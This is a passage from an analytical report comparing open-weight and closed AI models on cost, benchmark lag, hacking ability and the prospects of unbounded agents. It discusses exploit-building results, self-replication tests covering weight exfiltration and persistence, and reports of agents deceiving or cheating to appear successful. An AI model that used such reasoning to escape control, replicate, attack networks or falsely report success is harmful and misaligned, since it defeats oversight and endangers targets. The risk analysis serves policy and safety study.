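These estimates assume that the hardware runs at full capacity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and leave out staff costs. More importantly, they hold API prices constant. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If a deployer's yearly API bill would be *B* at today's prices and prices fall fivefold a year, all its future bills total *B* / ln 5, or about 0.62 *B*, which is seven and a half months of spending at today's rate. Hardware with a longer payback period than that would never pay for itself. The real limit is somewhat longer, because part of the fall in prices comes from more efficient models, which a hardware owner can also download. Even so, saving money is a weak reason to self-host a large model unless the deployer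 has a great deal of work for it.

### How good are the models that fit on one gaming card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single RTX 5090 could run models matching the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small Korean model from July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

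That estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes no newer one for consumer hardware. Recent scores suggest that small models have kept improving quickly. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the model scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. Lambda reports 62.1% for GLM-5.2, which is about 27 times as large and came out two months earlier. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at a command line, with Qwen3.8-27B at 73% and GLM-5.2 at 81%.

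Taken at face value, these scores would mean that one gaming card can nearly match a $300,000 server. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, Osman (2026) forecast that GLM-5.2's abilities would take roughly 18 months to reach an RTX 5090. Epoch's caution about tuning is a good reason to think the small model is further behind than its best score suggests. Its scores may also come from the uncompressed version, which needs 54 GB, too much for the card.

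People who use small models as agents describe them as helpful but limited. Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models locally, says he uses one almost daily for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka found that mixture-of-experts models of about 30 billion parameters could solve challenging coding problems at around 40 tokens a second on a Mac or a small NVIDIA desktop. That is fast enough for everyday work, and probably for the restocking agent too, since comparing prices and filling in order forms is easier than repairing software.

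### How much skill does it take?

Starting a large model takes less skill than running it well. Lambda's instructions for GLM-5.2 are to rent a server, connect to it and enter one command, which downloads the model and opens an API similar to OpenAI's. vLLM still rates the job as "advanced". SGLang found that changing one setting, the amount of input the server processes at once, raised output by 34% to 78% on long prompts. An inexperienced deployer could easily miss such a setting and get much less work out of the same server.

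Some faults are hard to notice. Earlier versions of SGLang's software for certain AMD chips made small calculation errors that built up through the model's layers. The model's short factual answers still looked fine, but its scores on a school mathematics test fell to about zero. A deployer who tested the model with only a few simple questions before leaving an agent running would have missed the problem. With a hosted model, finding such faults is mostly the host's job.

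The agent software is easier to get because it is usually separate from the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a self-hosted GLM-5.2 with only a change of settings. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw are also available. NVIDIA's *From RTX to Spark* describes NemoClaw, an add-on that makes OpenClaw more secure and lets it use local models. A deployer who loses access to a closed model may therefore be able to keep most of the agent and replace only the model.

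### Who can self-host which models?

Governments, large companies and well-funded criminal groups can run the best open-weight models continuously. Running Kimi K3 this way costs at least $82,000 a month at Amazon's rates, and more to serve many users. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production, according to Northflank, a cloud company. A mid-sized firm can run GLM-5.2 if it can spare a few hundred thousand dollars a year and an engineer. Its successor, GLM-5.3, seems to need similar hardware, since NVIDIA gives one set of instructions for both.

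Individuals and small firms can own the hardware to run a model of about 30 billion parameters and leave an agent running for the price of the electricity. Those with more to spend can run mid-sized models such as Laguna S 2.1, a coding model with 118 billion parameters from the AI company Poolside. NVIDIA offers a 4-bit version for local use that needs about 59 GB.

The best models are more affordable for short jobs than the monthly figures suggest. A day on eight H200s costs between about $740 and $1,150 at the lower rates above, which many individuals could pay if a cloud company accepts them as customers and has a server free. Cost is therefore a poor barrier to a one-day attack, but a much better one to an unbounded agent, whose deployer has to keep paying for as long as it runs.

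Everyone else who wants to run a top open-weight model around the clock has to buy it by the token, from its developer or a third-party host. If the restocking agent used 100 million tokens a week, GLM-5.2 would cost the firm about $200 a month at Z.ai's prices, less than 1% of the rent for a server. Most deployers therefore have a strong financial reason to buy from a company that could check what they are doing, even if it may not do so.

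## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

On most measures from 2026, the best open-weight model was about as good as the best closed model had been three to seven months earlier. The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Some private tests show a lag of eight months or more. Even a lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in what two models can do.

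### How is a lag calculated?

To measure the lag, an analyst finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on the same test, then counts the days between their releases. Raschka did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

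By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when a new open-weight leader appears, so measuring it only at release gives a lower figure than the average lag that deployers experience. If a new open-weight leader came out every 100 days, each one 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 100/2 = 114 days.

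The calculation also shows only how long ago closed models reached the current level of open-weight models. It does not predict when open-weight models will match the best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368 on the same index.

### How do analysts combine many tests into one score?

A single benchmark is a poor guide to general ability, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. On its scale, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150 points. For comparison, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

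Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how an open-weight model's lag in time can differ from its distance in points from the best closed model. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to pass that level seems to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the lag was five months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score of 159.4 increased the distance to almost eight points, while the lag grew by three days.

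Small errors in a score can change the lag a lot. GPT-5 scored only 1.6 points below Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. But an error that moved every model's score together wouldn't affect the lag.

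The US government's CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are then e^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). CAISI plots ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies these odds by ten, as in chess ratings. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves once in ten attempts, the stronger one succeeds about 53% of the time.

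CAISI fitted its overall scale to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. In the formula, tasks differ only in difficulty, so it can't represent a model that is good at one kind of task and bad at another. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber ability.

### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Seven months later, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the comparison for models released since January 2026. It found a gap of four months, or eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

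The four-month lag is shorter than the roughly seven months that eight points would normally take at 14 points a year, partly because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open-weight model's score usually passes it by some margin, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Kimi K2.6. That margin adds to the gap in points but not to the lag in months.

CAISI estimated a longer gap. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A Mozilla report estimated the gap at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

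It is hard to find a steady trend in these figures. Raschka calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in summer 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on a different Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin gave this projection little weight and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag on Raschka's index was 93 days.

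Meanwhile, closed models have been improving faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 ECI points in November. That is about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score from April, or roughly a year's usual progress in under seven months. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates its scores over time. But if it is approximately right, a three-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

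These figures describe the best open-weight models from any country, which are Chinese. A deployer that can't use a Chinese model, perhaps because its customers or government object, is further behind. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that until October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. It estimated that Meta's Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam then cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half. Amazon's Ergo became the best American open-weight model on 1 December. According to Raschka, it was 175 days behind closed models at release, and about as capable as Claude Fable 5, released in June.

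### Estimates of cyber ability

Governments have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on hacking. Britain's AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

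For the other test, AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

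Across the two tests, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the lag in cyber ability seems to have narrowed. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

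CAISI's estimate agrees with the shorter end. On its cyber scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which is just over four months older. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that instead measured how long a task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On this measure, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months. Among models released since 2024, the task length doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could presumably manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

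In June 2026, a four-month lag meant a very large difference in capability, because Anthropic had produced Claude Mythos Preview after Opus 4.6 and before GLM-5.2. In one experiment, Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic ran the experiment again. GLM-5.2 was therefore still far behind Mythos Preview when it matched Opus 4.6. The ten Chrome tasks on which CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that gives credit for partial progress towards a complete attack. On the full set, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

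The press nonetheless reported in July that GLM-5.2 had caught up. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that it had matched Mythos at finding bugs, citing tests by the security company Semgrep. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, and the two abilities don't have to advance together, so both results can be true.

Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in July but remained well behind. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones":

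| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 runs | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws for which the model achieved code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Code execution, the most severe result ExploitBench records, means running the attacker's own program on the target. Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from partial progress, so the percentage alone overstates its usefulness to an attacker. In the network attack, Kimi K3 usually stopped around the middle but finished once. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it. Ten runs are too few for precise success rates, and the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

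### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In a joint report that November, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited an unnamed American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits "at a level comparable to Mythos Preview". The committees concluded that the assumption of a six-month lag no longer held in cybersecurity.

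*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), evidently a post by Anthropic, reports that the company's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start before attackers obtained similarly capable models, and that such models have now arrived. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its view of a rival's dangers deserves some caution. However, the post also cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

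Z.ai's own scores, from its model page *GLM-5.3*, allow a more direct check:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for Chrome flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in 2 hours, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
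| ExploitGym: exploits completed in 6 hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also noted. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the Fable 5 figures to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

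Z.ai's comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview, but CAISI measured it at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. The two set-ups weren't identical, and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both organisations tested, are two to three points higher than CAISI's. Subtracting a similar amount would put GLM-5.3 at about 52%, a little below Mythos Preview and far above the 38.1% that CAISI measured for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's claim therefore looks approximately right on this benchmark.

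Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so matching it in late August still meant a lag of four to five months, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models that were much better at building exploits. The committees were right that this lag is shorter than six months, but the difference is small given how imprecise lags are. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached the older figure again, using a version of the ECI for cyber ability. The estimates may be compatible. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as about equal to the top closed models of six to seven months before. Six to seven months before October is March or April, close to when Mythos Preview appeared.

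An experiment by Epoch AI gives more concrete evidence that GLM-5.3 is past the level of Opus 4.6. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. It then built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases without human help. The task differs from Anthropic's Firefox experiment, since a published fix helps to show where the flaw is, but Opus 4.6 had hardly ever produced a working exploit by itself.

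Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that in separate tests the model broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Cheating raises a model's score without raising its ability. Z.ai took some precautions against it, such as blocking most websites during the cyber tests.

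### Why do the estimates disagree?

| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability (ECI) | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, 15 benchmarks | 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
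| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability (a version of the ECI) | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

Contamination is probably the most important reason to distrust the shorter estimates. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so that the model can partly recall answers it should work out. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without copying its answers. Both are easier with public benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew.

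CAISI found the same pattern with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench but by 12 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software.

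Private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often use third-party hosts instead of the Chinese developers' own services, and some of these hosts run the models with small faults. That could explain part of the difference across the 17 benchmarks, but not the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

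Old benchmarks also make models look alike. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set. On a 2025 mathematics contest, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, scores too close to 100% to show much about which model is better at mathematics. Harder versions of a benchmark can reveal a wider gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Z.ai reports 88.2% for GLM-5.3 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on version 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3% and the best closed model 34.6%. According to Anthropic, no public benchmark for building exploits was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within a month, and without them the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview would have been much harder to see.

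The lag also varies with the subject of the test, though not consistently. CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber ability than overall, while Epoch AI's figures show a longer one. The lag can also be long on tasks that few developers train for. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

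A low token limit can hide a difference between models. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, where it stalled. With a much smaller limit, AISI might have concluded that there was no lag. The time limit had a similar but milder effect in ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 completed 24% more tasks with six hours instead of two, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 36% more. Budgets also affect absolute scores, and they differ greatly between studies. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for each task it had failed raised the length of task it could complete half the time from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

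A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance through instructions, tools and settings. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers. AISI did no special tuning for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off closed models' external safeguards for its capability tests. This is the right way to compare ability, but an ordinary customer who asked one of these models for an exploit would get less help than the scores suggest.

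Outsiders don't know exactly when a closed model first reached a given level. Raschka counts only models on public sale and points out that companies may have had the same abilities in private earlier. For example, according to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so an open-weight model that matched o3 would be four months further behind if the gap were measured from the announcement instead of the release. Open-weight developers have private models too, but they usually have less reason to hold them back for long.

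### Does distillation keep the gap small?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those outputs, because the stronger model's developer has already done the difficult part. Distillation could explain why open-weight developers with far fewer chips stay only months behind, and why they rarely get ahead. A developer can't distill a closed model until it has access to it, and then it needs time to collect outputs, train on them and release the result.

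The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to this. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models on a large scale. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Its developers would have had little time to distill GPT-5.5, which came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, though the late stages of training can be quick.

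GLM-5.3's progress is harder to explain by distillation. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments and found that its hacking ability grew faster than expected. Distillation can be part of post-training, so this account doesn't rule it out. But Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and when it began selling Fable 5 in June, it diverted requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Z.ai would therefore have had trouble collecting many examples of the skill that improved most in GLM-5.3, though it may have obtained some through other models or false accounts. The main cause seems more likely to be practice on tasks where a computer can check whether an exploit works, which a provider can't prevent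 by vetting its customers.

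## What does an agent without limits lose on a weaker model?

A model that trails the best by a few months can do some kinds of harm almost as well and others much less well. The difference depends mostly on how many steps in a row the agent has to get right and how serious the consequences of a mistake are for it.

### How do small differences add up over a long task?

Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake anywhere ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it finishes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 98%, only 13% of the time. These two agents would score one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but the first finishes the task almost three times as often as the second. On a task of 300 steps, their chances are 4.9% and 0.23%, so the first finishes about 21 times as often.

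An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 98%, that falls to about 34 steps, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the length of task the agent can manage.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but real agents repair some. If the weaker agent fixed half its mistakes and the stronger one fixed none, they would do equally well. However, the stronger model is probably also better at repairs, which would widen the gap. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that even leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent can also complete many tasks despite mistakes. If the restocking agent orders the wrong paper once, it can still keep the shelves full for the rest of the year.

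### When does trying again close the gap?

An agent without limits can keep trying. If each try independently has a 13% chance of success, five tries succeed at least once about half the time, since 1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50. Three tries give a 34% chance, which nearly matches the stronger agent's single try. But the number of tries needed grows quickly with the length of the task. At 300 steps, the weaker agent needs about 21 tries to match one by the stronger agent.

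Extra tries can be cheap on an open-weight model. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so about 44 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. The saving is much smaller with GLM-5.2, a better open-weight model. It cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, so about 2.5 GLM runs cost as much as one Opus run.

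Repetition helps even more if the agent can save its progress. Suppose it divides the 100 steps into ten equal stages, checks its work after each one, and allows itself three tries per stage. The weaker agent completes a stage 82% of the time on one try and 99.4% of the time within three. It therefore finishes the whole task 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the stronger agent.

These calculations treat each try as independent, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a single try works about half the time. If tries were independent, an agent given five would succeed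 at least once 97% of the time. But because GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks, more tries can't raise its success rate above about two thirds.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Willison quotes. On 100 difficult software exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%. If tries were independent, GLM-5.3 would need 17 for an even chance of success and Mythos Preview would need 12, a small difference for an agent that can run all night. But GLM-5.2 never succeeded, and more tries are unlikely to help it much.

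The agent also needs a way to tell which try worked. That is easy if the goal is a payment, which either arrives or doesn't, but harder if the agent has to judge its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One finding was that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. A deployer who lets such an agent repeat a task until it reports success may get a false report.

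Repetition loses most of its value when a failed try alerts the target. Let *q* be the chance that one try succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed try leads the target to notice and shut the agent out. Even with unlimited tries, the agent's overall chance of success is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

If the target notices half of all failures, the weaker agent succeeds 23% of the time and the stronger one 54%. If the target notices only one failure in ten, the figures rise to 60% and 85%. Model quality therefore matters more against a watchful target. The simulated network that Kimi K3 got through once in ten runs had no defenders, so UK AISI / CAISI's result shows only what repeated attempts can achieve against a target that never reacts.

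### How long a task can an open-weight agent finish?

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Human experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each task takes them. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts those success rates.

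METR has measured several open-weight models. This table compares them with closed models, all on the original version of the test:

| Model | Released | Weights | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 45 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 2 hours 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
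| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 58 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Closed | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's 50% time horizon seven months earlier. That lag was longer than the three months Epoch AI found on its general index at around the same time. METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through a third-party host, which may have lowered its score.

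Opus 4.5 could handle tasks five times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking at 50% reliability, but only about twice as long at 80%. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of work, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). But Kimi K2 Thinking's is about a fifth, and Opus 4.5's is less than a tenth. Success seems to fall more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, probably because some short tasks are very hard for an agent and some long ones are easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds a statistical model that predicts success better than METR's method, so the horizons are best read as rough comparisons.

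They are also out of date for open-weight models. METR's log of updates runs to May 2026 but includes no open-weight model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which METR gave a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on a newer, larger set of tasks. If the similarity holds on those tasks, a rough estimate is that GLM-5.2 could finish tasks that take an expert most of a working day about half the time. By May 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview probably at least 16, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

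Open-weight models have since improved further. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on one of its indexes, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, according to Willison. That three-point difference doesn't show how reliable the two models are over hundreds of steps.

The lag gives another way to estimate the loss. According to AISI, METR's results imply that time horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind has about half the horizon of the best model (2^(−4/4.2) = 0.52), and a model seven months behind has about a third. The agent that got 98% of its steps right also had half the horizon of the one that got 99% right.

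A time horizon does not limit how long an agent can keep running. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, sending a million emails is a very short task done a million times, so a model with a time horizon of a few minutes could keep doing it for months.

### Can an agent pay for itself and keep running?

To survive without its deployer's help, an agent needs money, a computer and a way to recover from interruptions. *RepliBench* (2025), AISI's benchmark for these skills, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. AISI tests the skills separately in a closed environment, using simulated payment and cloud companies where it can.

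In 2025, researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

Scores on tests of this kind had been rising quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts success rates on its self-replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world. It also had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

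Those results are a year old, and the best open-weight models are probably now more capable than the models AISI tested, since GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model released after the tests. Open weights also remove some obstacles. An agent doesn't need to steal weights that anyone can download, and a willing deployer can pass the identity check, pay the first bill and keep the machine switched on, which covers much of what the tested models struggled to do.

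The more capable open-weight models need more expensive hardware because they are larger. Each copy of GLM-5.2 needs a server that costs about $300,000, whereas a model of 27 billion parameters needs one gaming graphics card. The smaller model could run on far more machines but would be worse at getting access to them.

There is less evidence on whether these agents could earn a living. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored $4,432 on Vending-Bench 2, which tests how well an agent runs a simulated business over a long period. This is very different from making real money, which involves dealing with competitors, banks and tax offices.

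### Which harms need a strong model?

Spam needs very little capability, because each message is a separate attempt and a failure costs almost nothing. If a weaker model fools half as many people per message, the agent can send twice as many messages. An intrusion into a defended network is much harder to make up for with volume, because the agent has to complete a long chain of steps and each failure may alert someone. The table applies this reasoning to other harms:

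| Harm | What the agent has to do | How much a weaker model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and nuisance | Repeat a short task many times | Little |
| Fraud against many people | Hold a convincing conversation with each target | Little to moderate, since it can move on to the next person |
| Attacks on someone's reputation | Find information, write and publish | Little, since the text can do damage even if it is wrong |
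| Break-ins at poorly defended organisations | Complete a chain of technical steps at any one of many targets | Moderate |
| Sustained intrusion into a defended network | Complete a long chain without alerting anyone | A lot |
| Large-scale acquisition of money and computing power | Pass checks and keep many machines running for months | A lot |

This ranking is a judgement, and the data to test it are limited. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

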